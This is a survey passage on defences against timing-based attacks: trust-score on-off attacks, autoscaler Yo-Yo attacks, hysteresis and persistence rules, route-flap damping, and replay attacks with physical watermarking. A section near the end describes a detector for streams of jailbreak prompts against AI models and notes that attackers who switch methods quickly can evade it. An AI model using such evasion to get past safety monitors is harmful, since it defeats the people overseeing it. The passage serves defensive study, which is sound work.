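Kang and Wu call a score resistant to on-off attacks if a run of corrupted pieces always lowers trust by more than an equally long run of clean pieces raises it. To ensure this, they require ρ > ln(1 + 1/η). That condition is not sufficient for every η, because a peer with a short record may have little trust to lose and much to gain. However, the settings in their simulations meet the definition once a peer has sent at least one clean piece.

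The formula reduces trust just as much for accidental damage, because network congestion can damage pieces in transit and the receiver can't tell this from sabotage. If 1% of an honest peer's pieces were damaged, it would have about ten damaged pieces after sending 1,000, and its trust would fall below 0.001.

Kang and Wu therefore let old records fade, with bad ones fading more slowly than good ones. This helps honest peers recover, but it also lets attackers wait for their trust to recover between attacks. Suppose the count of corrupted pieces halves every hour and a peer always has plenty of clean pieces on record. If the peer sends one corrupted piece every four hours, its trust falls to about 0.48 each time and recovers to about 0.95 before the next attack.

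They also replace the single cut-off with two. A peer always deals with others whose trust is at least 0.9, never with those below 0.5, and with the rest half the time. In a simulation where 20% of peers were malicious, this gave a higher data rate than a single threshold of 0.8 because it wrongly excluded fewer honest peers with bad connections. The advantage grew as the network got worse.

### Windows, recent behaviour and timing

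Many systems give more weight to recent behaviour, either by keeping only the latest n ratings or by discounting older ones. Lygizou and Kalles (2025), in *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that forgetting at a fixed rate works poorly because behaviour changes at different speeds and times. Behaviour may also change for innocent reasons, such as a weak battery or a congested network. In their model, each service provider checks its performance after every task and classifies itself as bad if it falls below a threshold. This catches sudden faults quickly, but it offers little protection against deliberate cheating because the model assumes providers are honest.

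An attacker can also time good behaviour to fall just before an assessment. *An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (Ziauddin, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 devices rating a provider that alternated between good and bad service in 100-second cycles. A server calculated the provider's trust score at the end of each cycle. Two existing methods, which favour recent ratings, scored the provider higher when each cycle ended with good service than when it ended with bad.

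Their alternative lengthens the window when ratings are scarce, so that old offences don't drop out too soon. It also multiplies the score by a penalty of 1/(low ratings + 1)^0.25. One low rating in the window lowers a provider's score by 16%, and ten lower it by 45%. The server then averages the result with the previous score, weighting both equally, so that a few good transactions can't restore trust at once.

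The table shows how much lower the attacker's trust score was than under each of the two existing methods, ATMRF and TMRF.

| Bad service in each 100 seconds | Order | Lower than ATMRF by | Lower than TMRF by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | bad first | 71% | 69% |
| 30 seconds | good first | 66% | 68% |
| 50 seconds | bad first | 55% | 54% |
| 50 seconds | good first | 28% | 47% |
| 70 seconds | bad first | 23% | 24% |
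| 70 seconds | good first | 2% | 10% |

The method helps most against attackers who behave well most of the time, the kind the other two methods handle worst. Ziauddin and colleagues describe the average difference from TMRF as a 44% improvement in detection accuracy, but it is a difference in trust scores, so it does not show how many more attackers a system would exclude.

When 10% of the devices gave honest providers unfairly low ratings, the new method's error in scoring those providers was almost 60% higher than ATMRF's, partly because its caution makes it slower to raise trust. Ziauddin and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to past behavior than to present behavior condemns fewer honest providers for occasional faults but takes longer to catch attackers.

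### A system in which oscillation gained little

On-off attacks don't always work well. *ReDS* (Akavipat, Al-Ameen and colleagues, 2018) studies networks in which computers find files by passing queries to one another, with no central directory. A malicious computer can return a false location. ReDS sends several queries for the same target along different routes, compares the answers, and raises or lowers the scores of the computers along each route.

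For each step, a computer chooses among a few contacts, with a probability proportional to each contact's score raised to a power β. After each query, the new score is

α × latest result + (1 − α) × old score,

so a higher α means faster learning. Akavipat and colleagues calculated the effect of an attacker who alternates between good and bad behaviour, with one malicious contact, one honest contact with a fixed score, and nobody joining or leaving.

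Suppose the two contacts start with equal scores. The table shows how often the malicious one would be chosen after a single attack.

| Learning rate α | β = 1 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 33% | almost never |

With β at 100, even a 1% difference in scores matters a great deal. In the analysis, an attacker facing slow learning at this setting could attack at most 7.1% of queries, and had to behave honestly most of the time to do so. With fast learning, the attacker could attack exactly once. When β was 1, the attacker could still attack a substantial fraction of queries, so reputation scores alone do not explain the result.

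ReDS differs from the systems above mainly because its contacts compete. An attacker can stay just above a fixed threshold, but in ReDS it has to match an honest rival. An attacker that falls behind receives fewer queries, and so has fewer chances to regain trust. ReDS also compares several answers, which exposes attacks that a single query would miss. Neither feature would help if every available contact were malicious.

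The harshest setting may also be unfair to honest contacts, since one accidental failure could exclude them almost permanently. The analysis doesn't measure this harm because it holds the honest contact's score constant.

Akavipat and colleagues also simulated whole networks in which computers joined and left. In one with 1,000 computers, 20% of them malicious, attackers who manipulated every query they could made about 7% of searches fail without ReDS and 1.5% fail with it. Attackers did best against ReDS by manipulating only about 60% of queries, which raised the failure rate slightly, to 2.1%.

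ReDS relies on each computer's own experience. Sharing scores would weaken it, because an attacker could then cheat the computers that use it most and serve the others well, instead of alternating between periods of good and bad service. In a simulation of shared scores, an attacker that cheated only its heaviest user could attack half of the queries it received. That user still calculated a trust score of 0.8 for the attacker in 98.6% of cases, because the other computers shared good scores for it.

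An attacker can also leave and return under a new identity to lose a bad record. Akavipat and colleagues suggest discouraging this by giving newcomers a low initial score, though that also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Another attacker could interfere only with searches for one particular file and behave well otherwise, a problem that Akavipat and colleagues leave to future work.

### Attackers who are always slightly active

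An attacker can avoid the peaks of an on-off attack by making small changes continuously. Kurt and colleagues show that the attacker can keep the average evidence at zero by choosing a distribution equally far, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, from normal behaviour and from the attack the detector is designed to catch. For the sensor, that distribution is N(0.5,1), so on average each reading is half a unit too high but adds nothing to the total.

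As with the on-off condition, this is only an average, so chance variation eventually takes the total over the threshold. The next table applies a standard approximation to the sensor with a CUSUM threshold of 5.

| Error added to each reading | Average change in total per reading | Average readings until the alarm | Sum of errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 930 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 140 | 35 |
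| 0.5 | 0 | 38 | 19 |
| 1 | +0.5 | 10 | 10 |

The weaker attacks do more harm in total if the errors add up, as on an electricity meter that understates every bill. They may do no harm if only large errors are dangerous, as with a safety valve that opens at a fixed pressure.

An attacker who can replace readings can report exactly 0.5 every time instead of relying on averages. The total then never rises, and CUSUM never raises an alarm. Murguia and Ruths's "zero-alarm" attacks work this way, keeping the reported values just within the detector's limits.

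To detect weak attacks, Kurt and colleagues use a test that requires no assumptions about the attack. It sorts the last 80 values of a statistic that measures how far the readings are from their predictions into five ranges that are equally likely in normal operation. It raises an alarm if the counts are too uneven. A sensor stuck at 0.5 would put every value in the same range, and a test with these settings would typically raise an alarm after about 23 readings.

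In the grid simulation, the original detector tested for errors of at least 0.022. Against random errors no larger than 0.009, it took an average of 48.0 intervals to raise an alarm, and the version with both additional tests took 39.5. The improvement is modest because a test that doesn't model the attack needs many observations to be reliable.

Tuning the detector to smaller errors has limits too. An error of θ in every reading adds an average of θ²/2 of evidence per reading, so at a fixed threshold, halving the error makes detection take about four times as long. The total error before detection roughly doubles, even when the detector is designed for exactly that attack.

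An attacker who plans to tamper with n readings can use this to remain covert, meaning that no detector does much better than guessing. Pinsker's inequality limits how well any test can separate two distributions with a given divergence. It implies that if the attacker adds an error of 0.2/√n to each reading, any detector's chance of raising an alarm during the attack is at most 10 percentage points higher than its chance of a false alarm over the same period.

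| Readings attacked | Error in each reading | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 200 |

The total grows with the square root of the number of readings, so a patient attacker can do unlimited cumulative damage while each reading becomes more accurate. No choice of threshold changes this, because the limit comes from the noise in the readings. Occasionally checking the meter against a more precise one that the attacker can't reach would expose the accumulated error.

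## Forced switching, and the use of two thresholds and waiting times

Forced switching makes a system change its conclusion repeatedly, wasting time or money with each change, whereas an on-off attacker tries to keep the conclusion unchanged. Researchers have measured this in cloud computing. Many websites run on rented servers and use autoscaling, which adds servers when the load rises above one threshold and removes them when it falls below another. New servers can take minutes to start, and the website's owner pays for them even when they have no work to do.

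### When adding a server leads to its removal

Badly chosen thresholds can make an autoscaler add and remove servers endlessly under a constant load. *Auto-scaling Web Applications in Clouds* (Qu, Calheiros and Buyya, 2016) gives the example of an autoscaler that adds a server when the load is above 70% of capacity and removes one when it is below 50%. If a single server is running at 71%, the autoscaler adds a second, and the load on each falls to about 35%. The autoscaler then removes the second server, the first returns to 71%, and the cycle repeats.

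To prevent this, the gap between the thresholds has to allow for the effect of the autoscaler's own action. Suppose n servers share the work equally, and the autoscaler adds another when their average load just exceeds an upper threshold U. The same work now occupies n + 1 servers, so the average load falls to U × n/(n + 1). The autoscaler keeps the new server only if the lower threshold L is below that level:

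L < U × n/(n + 1).

| Servers before and after | Load after the addition, if U is 70% |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 35.0% |
| 2 to 3 | 46.7% |
| 3 to 4 | 52.5% |
| 10 to 11 | 63.6% |

With a lower threshold of 50%, the autoscaler can oscillate between one and two servers or between two and three, but not in larger groups. A lower threshold of 30% would prevent this oscillation, but a site with ten servers would then keep all of them until they were 70% idle. Qu and colleagues describe an autoscaler that avoids this waste by raising the lower threshold as the number of servers grows.

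An attacker can exploit the flaw with a steady stream of requests, without sending bursts. If honest visitors load a single server to 60%, a stream that adds 11 percentage points is enough to start the cycle.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on groups of servers, avoids this trap by rounding up. It multiplies the current number of copies of a program by the ratio of measured load to target load, then rounds up to a whole number. With a target of 50%, one copy at 71% gives 1.42, so Kubernetes runs two. The load on each is then 35.5%, and two copies at 35.5% again give 1.42, so Kubernetes keeps both. It also leaves the number of copies unchanged when the load is within 10% of the target.

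### The Yo-Yo attack

Even a well-configured autoscaler has to respond to real rises and falls in load. *Yo-Yo Attack* (Sides, Bremler-Barr and Rosensweig, 2015) describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker sends a burst of requests until the autoscaler has added servers, stops until it has removed them, and then starts again.

Companies often rely on autoscaling to survive a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a site with requests and the extra servers absorb the flood. *DDoS attack on cloud auto-scaling mechanisms* (Bremler-Barr, Brosh and Sides, 2017) describes how the Yo-Yo attack slows such a site down, because each burst of requests arrives when the extra servers are gone. Attacks on autoscaled sites were commonly believed only to increase the owner's bill, which the Yo-Yo attack also does.

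*DDoS and Cloud Auto-Scaling Mechanism* (Cohen Gadol, 2016) calculates the damage for a medium-sized shopping site with ten servers. The attacker adds twice the normal traffic. The autoscaler acts after one minute of overload, and new servers take two minutes to start.

| Attack | Attacker's traffic, compared with a constant flood | Extra servers, on average | Extra load per server, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
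| Constant flood | 100% | 200% | about 0% |
| Yo-Yo, autoscaler adds all servers at once | 50% | 166% | 100% |
| Yo-Yo, autoscaler adds one server at a time | 50% | 100% | 30% |

The Yo-Yo attack uses half the traffic of a flood but causes up to 83% of the extra server costs that a flood does, and it doubles the average load per server. Both effects are larger for the autoscaler that adjusts faster. A test on Amazon's cloud service produced the pattern the model predicts, and errors continued for a while after each burst ended.

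In *Kubernetes Autoscaling*, Ben David and Bremler-Barr repeated the attack on Google's cloud service in 2021. Kubernetes starts copies of a program within seconds if its rented machines have room, but it needs about two minutes to start another machine. The attacker sent 20 times the normal traffic for ten minutes, then nothing for 20 minutes. The attack used a third of the traffic of a constant flood of the same strength and caused 71% of the economic damage. It slowed responses by an average of 1.15 times the normal response time, compared with 0.75 times for the flood. On a system without Kubernetes, the attack slowed responses by 1.66 times the normal response time and caused the same economic damage.

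Much of the cost came from the delay in removing machines. Kubernetes kept the idle copies for five minutes after a burst and the empty machines for another ten. Each burst raised the number of machines from 4 to 32, so the owner paid for about seven machine-hours of idle time per burst.

Ben David and Bremler-Barr also trained a classifier to recognise the attack from response times, processor load and the numbers of machines and program copies. It detected every attack in the test data, and about one in nine of its alarms was false. They report its accuracy as 94% in one place and 95% in another. The classifier needs at least three cycles of data, or an hour and a half at the timing above. The data covered 21 attacks and a similar amount of normal traffic, all generated in a laboratory. The normal traffic was continuous and always weaker than the attacks, so the test does not show whether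 the classifier can distinguish an attack from normal traffic that comes in waves.

A regular cycle is easy to spot, so Chamberlain, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Kubernetes Autoscaling for Economic Denial of Sustainability*, expect more sophisticated attackers to avoid it and send extra traffic when legitimate demand is already high. They found that a stronger attack can do less economic damage per unit of traffic.

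### Capping the response

A limit on the number of servers caps the bill, but it also restricts how many honest visitors the site can serve. Two systems published in 2026 are designed to apply a stricter limit only when the traffic looks malicious.

*SPARK* (Jiang, 2026) describes an autoscaler that stops adding servers beyond a cap, whatever the demand, when fewer than 85% of responses report success. In a test where 20% of requests were malformed, an ordinary autoscaler expanded to 15 copies of the program, while SPARK stopped at 8. SPARK can also add capacity ahead of predicted demand. In a separate test with a sudden surge of legitimate traffic, this cut the delay in scaling from 42 to 19 seconds and the share of requests that timed out from 18.7% to 12.6%.

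Jiang did not test SPARK against Yo-Yo bursts. An attacker who sends valid requests could keep the success rate high and avoid the cap. Someone who wants to slow the site could send malformed requests during a genuine surge to trigger the cap. At 500 honest requests a second, about 90 malformed ones would bring the success rate below 85%, unless an earlier filter removed them. An overloaded server may also return errors to honest visitors, which would lower the rate just when the site needs more capacity.

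The second system shows that such a cap can increase server errors. *Automatic Adjustment of HPA Parameters and Attack Prevention in Kubernetes Using Random Forests* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, which redirects suspicious visitors to an isolated server. It also cuts the maximum number of program copies from five to one if the share of attack traffic exceeds a threshold. In tests with 200,000 requests, 12% of which searched for sensitive pages, the site returned an average of 1,434 server errors with a threshold of 10% and 489 with a threshold of 20%.

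At the higher threshold, the cap never came into force and the system only redirected suspicious visitors, so the site did better. The test shows that an attacker who triggers a cap can make the defence reduce the service, though it did not involve Yo-Yo bursts either.

### Hysteresis

Hysteresis, with its separate thresholds for entering and leaving a state, can prevent switching caused by errors in the score. Suppose the true value stays constant and the measured score is never wrong by more than e. The system can enter the state only if the true value is at least U − e, and can leave it only if the true value is at most L + e. No single true value meets both conditions if

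U − L > 2e.

The margin must therefore exceed twice the error bound. If a load meter may be wrong by 3 percentage points in either direction, the thresholds must be more than 6 points apart.

Autoscaling needs a wider gap between the thresholds because adding a server lowers the load on each one. The condition becomes L < (U − e) × n/(n + 1) − e, where n is the number of servers before the addition. With one server, an upper threshold of 70% and the same meter, the lower threshold must be below 30.5%, compared with 35% for a perfect meter.

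The designer can treat an attacker's influence as another error, provided it has a limit. If the attacker can move the score by up to a in either direction, the margin must exceed 2(e + a). If the attacker can only raise the score, for example by sending requests, the margin must exceed 2e + a. But no practical margin can absorb 20 times the normal traffic, and such traffic is real load rather than a measurement error. Hysteresis increases the swing needed to force a switch, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can produce swings that large.

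Chamberlain and colleagues calculated the autoscaling policy that minimises the combined cost of servers and of penalties for slow or refused requests. The best policy generally used hysteresis, with separate thresholds for adding and removing servers. When the cloud company charged for a minimum of one hour, however, removing a server early saved nothing, so the best policy had no lower threshold. An attacker could then no longer force the servers off, but a single burst of requests could leave the owner paying for them.

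When the score is between the two thresholds, the system's state depends on which one the score crossed last. A wide gap between the thresholds therefore reduces switching, but it also lets the system keep a conclusion after the evidence no longer supports it.

### Dwell and cool-down times

A dwell time limits how often a system can change state, however large the swings. If the system must stay in each state for at least ten minutes, it can make at most about six changes an hour. Autoscalers use a similar rule, a cool-down time, which is the minimum wait between scaling operations. Qu and colleagues advise making the cool-down at least as long as a new server takes to start, so that the autoscaler sees the effect of one change before making another. They warn that a cool-down time cannot correct badly chosen thresholds. The server at 71% would still go through its cycle, but more slowly.

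A system with a waiting time can't correct a wrong decision until the wait ends. An attacker who knows the length of the wait can act just after a change. If an autoscaler has just removed its spare servers and must wait ten minutes before adding any, the remaining servers must handle a burst of traffic alone for those ten minutes.

Designers therefore often use a short wait before adding servers and a long one before removing them. In the tests on Google's cloud service, Kubernetes waited one minute before adding servers and five minutes before removing them. Cohen Gadol recommends adding servers quickly and removing them gradually, which keeps the site fast but increases the bill. She also analysed an attack that exploits the slow removal, in which the attacker sends one long burst and then short bursts just often enough to stop the autoscaler from removing any servers. In her example,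 this cost half as much as a constant flood and kept just as many extra servers running, with almost no slowdown to alert the owner. A longer wait before removal lets the attacker send the short bursts less often.

Chamberlain and colleagues propose making the scaling decision partly random, which makes its timing harder to predict. In their proof of concept, per-minute charges under baseline traffic were 9.6% lower than under the standard Kubernetes rule, and the site dropped very few requests. This saving was in ordinary operation, so it does not show how much an attacker would lose by being unable to predict the timing.

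### Persistence rules

By waiting for several crossings of the threshold, a persistence rule makes false alarms much rarer. Suppose a normal reading has a 5% chance of crossing by accident. If the readings are independent, the chance that three particular readings in a row all cross is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%.

A monitor that takes one reading a minute and acts on every crossing would raise a false alarm about every 20 minutes. If it waited for three crossings in a row, the average time to a false alarm would be nearly six days.

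This calculation doesn't apply to forged readings, so an attacker only has to keep forging them for three steps instead of one. The calculation can also fail without an attacker, because one cause may push several successive readings over the threshold. For example, a site that is busy at noon will probably still be busy a minute later.

The attacker can also use the rule to avoid an alarm. If the alarm requires three crossings in a row, the attacker can repeat two bad steps and one good one indefinitely. If it requires any three crossings within five readings, the attacker can misbehave in only two of every five steps. In general, a rule of m crossings in N readings lets an attacker misbehave in up to (m − 1)/N of the steps.

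The next table compares the rules when normal readings have a 5% chance of crossing and readings during a real fault have a 70% chance.

| Rule | False alarm condition met at a given reading | Fault found within five readings | Bad steps an attacker can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crossing | 5% | 99.8% | none |
| Three in a row | 0.0125% | 55% | 67% |
| Three in five | 0.116% | 84% | 40% |

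The three-in-five rule is better at finding faults and leaves less room for an attacker, but it gives false alarms about nine times as often. It still gives far fewer than a rule that triggers on a single crossing.

Cohen Gadol analysed bursts that end just before an autoscaler's persistence rule would add servers. If each burst lasts 80% of the required minute, the average load per server rises by 160% and the autoscaler never adds any. The owner pays for no extra servers, but the site is slow most of the time.

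### Deadbands and delay timers

Factories and power stations use the same defences to stop alarms from repeatedly switching on and off. Engineers call the gap between the two alarm thresholds a deadband. A delay timer is a persistence rule that requires several consecutive readings past the relevant threshold before an alarm starts or clears.

When readings are independent, a deadband's error rates can be calculated from how often readings fall above or below it. Let a be the chance that a normal reading is above the upper threshold, and b the chance that it is below the lower one. The system then spends a share a/(a + b) of normal time in false alarm. If c and d are the same two chances during a fault, the system misses the fault for a share d/(c + d) of its duration, and the alarm first sounds after an average of 1/c readings.

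For a delay timer that requires n crossings in a row, let p be the chance that a normal reading crosses and q the chance during a fault. If the alarm clears at the first reading below the threshold, the system spends a share pⁿ of normal time in false alarm and misses 1 − qⁿ of the fault. The average time until the first alarm is

(1 − qⁿ) / (qⁿ × (1 − q)) readings.

The table applies these formulas to a sensor whose readings follow N(0,1) when there is no fault and N(2,1) during a fault. The upper threshold is 1.645, which 5% of fault-free readings exceed, and the deadband extends down to 0.5.

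| Rule | Normal time in false alarm | Fault time without an alarm | Average readings until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 5% | 36% | 1.6 |
| Deadband | 6.7% | 9.5% | 1.6 |
| Three in a row to start | 0.0125% | 74% | 7.9 |
| Three in a row to start and to clear | 0.04% | 20% | 7.9 |

The deadband keeps the alarm on during a fault without delaying its start, but slightly increases false alarm time. The delay timer nearly eliminates false alarms, but the alarm takes five times as long to react. If the timer delays only the start of the alarm, the alarm also turns off too easily, so it is off for most of the fault.

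A deadband is most useful when the true value lies close to the threshold. If readings vary around a single threshold, half above and half below, a new alarm starts every four readings on average. With a deadband two standard deviations wide, centred on the same value, a new alarm starts about every 13 readings on average. These figures assume random noise, but an attacker who can choose the readings can place each one just beyond the threshold that triggers the next switch.

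### A persistence rule for new jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make an AI model give a harmful answer it would normally refuse. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a persistence rule to recognise when a stream of jailbreak attempts comes from a new method. For each prompt, its detector, Persist-3, measures how unusual the model's internal response would be for each known method. It averages this evidence over the last ten prompts and picks the known method that fits best. If even that method fits badly at three consecutive steps, the detector raises an alarm.

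These three crossings are far from independent, because successive averages share nine of their ten prompts. Qian and colleagues account for this in their upper bound on the chance of a false alarm by counting the three averages as about 11 independent observations instead of 30. A single average counts as ten, so requiring three crossings adds little to the proven protection at a given threshold. It may help more in practice, because known methods tended to produce isolated crossings, while new ones tended to produce runs.

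Persist-3 bases each decision on only the last 12 prompts, so old evidence disappears quickly after the attacker changes method, but weak evidence never has time to build up. Qian and colleagues compared it with a detector that accumulates evidence over the whole stream. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that used a single known method. When the stream switched to a new method halfway through, Persist-3 detected the change 45.8% of the time and the cumulative detector 64.8%. Limiting the cumulative detector to the last ten prompts reduced its detection rate to 37.7%.

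Persist-3 was weaker when the attacker changed methods before 12 prompts had arrived, especially when known methods interrupted the new one. Forced switching can therefore hide an attack from a detector that waits for consistent evidence. New methods that resembled a known one were hard to detect however quickly the attacker switched.

Qian and colleagues then added each detector to two existing filters that judge prompts one at a time. After an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream. On recorded attacks, the interception rate for successful jailbreaks rose by 7.0 to 7.4 percentage points with Persist-3 and by 9.6 to 10.0 points with the cumulative detector. These figures assume that escalation always prevents the harmful answer.

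### When the penalty for switching hurts an honest party

Internet routers use a defence against switching, called route-flap damping, that can itself cut off an honest network. Routers exchange information about which networks they can reach and withdraw a route when a connection fails. A route that keeps disappearing and returning is said to flap, and each change makes other routers recalculate their paths. Damping adds a penalty to the route at each withdrawal, and the penalty fades over time. If it rises above an upper threshold, the router ignores the route until the penalty falls below a lower one.

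With settings long common on Cisco routers, each withdrawal of a route adds 1,000 points to its penalty, which halves every 15 minutes. The router suppresses the route above 2,000 points and accepts it again below 750. Three withdrawals in quick succession bring the penalty to almost 3,000, and it then takes about 30 minutes to fall to 750. An attacker who can interrupt a network's connection three times for a few seconds each can therefore make the network unreachable through that router for half an hour, even though the connection is working again.

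Keeping the route suppressed takes the attacker less effort than suppressing it the first time. When the router accepts the route again, the penalty is still 750, so two more interruptions raise it to about 2,750 and suppress the route for another 28 minutes. Even one ordinary failure can sometimes suppress a route. As a withdrawal spreads, routers may try several alternative paths before dropping the route, and a distant router can count these changes as repeated flapping.

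A higher upper threshold makes such accidents rarer. At 6,000 points, an attacker would need at least seven rapid interruptions, but the router would also tolerate more flapping from genuinely faulty connections. At either setting, the router attaches the penalty to the route regardless of who caused the changes, so the honest network is penalized even when someone else interrupted the connection.

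## Stale evidence: replayed, frozen and expired information

A router that suppresses a repaired route is acting on failures that have ended. The penalty was justified when the router added it and became wrong only because time passed. An attacker can exploit any system that treats old evidence as current, often without forging anything.

Suppose a warehouse stores vaccines that spoil above 8 °C. Its monitoring system can rely on stale evidence in four ways.

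| Case | What happens | System's conclusion | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | An intruder sends last week's temperature readings in place of today's | The store is at 5 °C | It is at 15 °C |
| Frozen feed | The link to the sensor fails and the system keeps the last reading | The store is at 5 °C | Nobody knows |
| Changed fact | A file gives a shelf life of six months, which the maker has since cut to four | A five-month-old batch is usable | It has expired |
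| Check before use | An inspector passes a batch at noon, the power fails at two, and the batch ships at six | The batch is sound | It has spoiled |

A digital signature shows who produced a message and that nobody has altered it since. All the messages in the table could carry valid signatures. Each was also accurate when recorded, so an auditor who compared it with the facts on that day would find no error.

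### Why replayed readings pass a residual test

The computer worm Stuxnet used a replay attack against Iran's uranium enrichment plant in 2010. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), it recorded 21 seconds of the plant's sensor values before each attack, then played them in a loop to the alarm software and the control room while it ran the centrifuges at destructive speeds. CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, an announcement of a talk by the control engineer Bruno Sinopoli, compares such attacks to intruders replaying old security video.

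A 21-second loop repeats even the random noise in the readings, so software that looked for exact repeats could detect it. A longer recording avoids such detection and can also pass a more general test.

A controller that keeps the water in a tank near a target level predicts the next reading at each step and compares it with the actual reading. It uses the difference, called the residual, to correct its estimate of the level, then computes a pump command from that estimate. A residual test raises an alarm when the sum of the squared residuals over a recent window exceeds a threshold.

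During a replay, the controller corrects its estimate towards the old readings. Its commands depend on the estimate, so they approach the old commands too. After a few steps, its predictions almost match those it made when the readings were new, and the residuals are just as small. The attacker can meanwhile send other commands to the pump without changing the residuals, because the real level no longer enters the calculation.

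Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, show that the gap between the new estimates and the old ones changes at each step by a factor of

F = (A + BL)(I − KC).

A describes how the plant's state carries over from one step to the next, B describes the effect of a command, and C describes how the state produces a reading. L turns the estimate into a command, K sets how strongly a reading corrects the estimate, and I is the identity matrix, which is 1 for a single tank. If the gap shrinks to zero, the test's detection rate falls to its false-alarm rate, so it does no better than a random alarm. If F makes the gap grow, the test will eventually detect the replay.

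For the tank, suppose A, B and C are all 1, and the random disturbances and sensor noise both have variance 1. If the controller gives equal weight to squared errors in the level and squared commands, the best choice is L = −0.618 and K = 0.618, which makes F about 0.146. Only 0.3% of the gap is left after three steps. A well-tuned controller is therefore easy to deceive, because the effect of its earlier estimates fades quickly.

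### Physical watermarking

Yilin Mo and Sinopoli proposed a remedy in 2009. The controller adds a small random amount to each command and keeps the sequence secret. These additions slightly change the pump's speed, which affects the water level. Replayed readings reflect old random amounts, but the controller's predictions account for the current ones, so a mismatch appears in the residual. The mismatch persists because the controller adds a new random amount at every step.

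This random signal, called a physical watermark, means the controller no longer issues the best commands. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014) write in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* that the method improves detection "by conceding control performance".

The formulas in the survey by Liu and colleagues give the size of this trade-off. If q is the variance of the watermark, the control cost for the tank, which is the average squared error plus the average squared command, rises from 2.24 to

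2.24 + 2.62q.

In normal operation, the squared residual averages 1 when divided by its usual variance, which is 2.62 for the tank. During a replay the average becomes

1 + 2q / (2.62 × (1 − F²)), or about 1 + 0.78q.

The factor of 2 arises because the old and new random amounts both contribute to the mismatch. The detection benefit and its drawback are both proportional to q, so the operator cannot increase one without increasing the other.

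The table applies these formulas. The third column shows how often a residual test over 50 readings with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect a replay. The last column shows approximately how many readings a test that also uses the secret sequence would need for its running likelihood ratio to reach 100.

| Increase in control cost | Standard deviation of watermark | Replay detected within 50 readings | Readings needed with the secret sequence |
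|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% | No detection |
| 10% | 0.29 | 10% | 270 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 45% | 51 |
| 100% | 0.92 | 83% | 24 |

The residual test uses only the size of the mismatch. A test that also uses today's random amounts can predict the mismatch's direction at each step, which provides about 16 times as much evidence per reading at a 10% performance loss. Liu and colleagues describe the best such test, which compares how probable each residual is in normal operation and under replay. Even so, collecting 270 readings may take too long for a plant that can fail within minutes.

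In a plant with several pumps and valves, the designer can somewhat reduce how much the watermark degrades control. Liu and colleagues report that the best watermark with independent random values puts all its variation into one fixed combination of the commands, chosen to have a large effect on the readings relative to the control performance lost. The operator can also add the watermark only at intervals, but a replay that starts and ends between two additions goes unnoticed. Making each random value depend on earlier ones allows a better trade-off between detection and control performance, but an attacker who guesses one value can predict others more easily.

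### Telling attacks from faults

Residuals also grow when equipment breaks. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and Sinopoli, 2017) uses a detector that can often tell a fault from an attack. It calculates the readings the watermark alone would produce, multiplies them by the readings that arrive, and adds up the products over a window. In normal operation the two move together, so the sum tends to be positive. A faulty machine usually still responds to the watermark, but replayed readings are unrelated to the current watermark, so their expected sum is zero.

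The detector skips moments when the watermark's expected effect is too small to measure, which prevents some false alarms but delays detection. Weerakkody and colleagues also make the controller discard some commands at random, so the readings must reflect both the added noise and the gaps. In some of their simulations, this detected attacks better than noise alone at the same level of control performance.

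The watermark shows only that readings are fresh. An attacker who adds 5 °C to every live reading leaves the response to the watermark intact, so the false readings still appear fresh. Weerakkody and colleagues suggest encrypting the readings so that an attacker cannot read the live values and add to them, but can only replace them.

Their attacker also cannot read the commands. Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro (2016), in *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks*, drop that assumption and consider an attacker who listens to both commands and readings, learns how the plant responds, and separates the watermark from the rest of the command. The attacker can then replace the old watermark's effect in the recorded readings with that of the current one. Rubio-Hernán and colleagues prove that the residual test cannot detect an attacker who estimates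 the watermark exactly, and their simulations of a chemical plant with four inputs and four outputs supported their conclusion that the original scheme is not robust. They propose combining several watermarks. Malware that controls the computer issuing the commands, as Stuxnet did, would not need to estimate the watermark if that computer generated it.

Liu and colleagues also describe a watermark that does not disturb the plant. Each sensor transforms its readings in a secret way and the controller reverses the transformation, so the commands stay optimal when there is no attack. If both ends keep changing the transformation, the controller decodes old readings wrongly, which makes them detectable. Every sensor needs equipment that can apply the transformation and stay synchronized with the controller.

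### Timestamps and challenges

Devices that can sign messages have simpler ways to prove that a message is recent. The sensor in the vaccine store could sign each reading together with the time, and the monitor could reject any reading more than 30 seconds old. Numbering the messages would also stop an intruder from repeating one within those 30 seconds.

This works only if the attacker cannot set either clock. An attacker who turns the monitor's clock back a week can use last week's recordings. If the attacker can instead set the sensor's clock forward a week, the sensor will sign readings dated next week, and the attacker can save them until then.

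The monitor and sensor don't need synchronized clocks if the monitor uses a challenge. It sends the sensor a random number, and the sensor signs its next reading together with that number. With 32-bit numbers there are about 4.3 billion challenges, so an attacker with a million recorded answers has a 0.02% chance of holding the right one, and longer numbers make that chance negligible.

A challenge proves that the sensor answered just now, but someone could have moved it into a box of ice. The physical watermark tests more of the chain because its signal has to pass through the plant before the sensor measures it. In the vaccine store, the watermark would be a small random change in the cooling, which a sensor in a box of ice would not register.

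### The frozen Luna price

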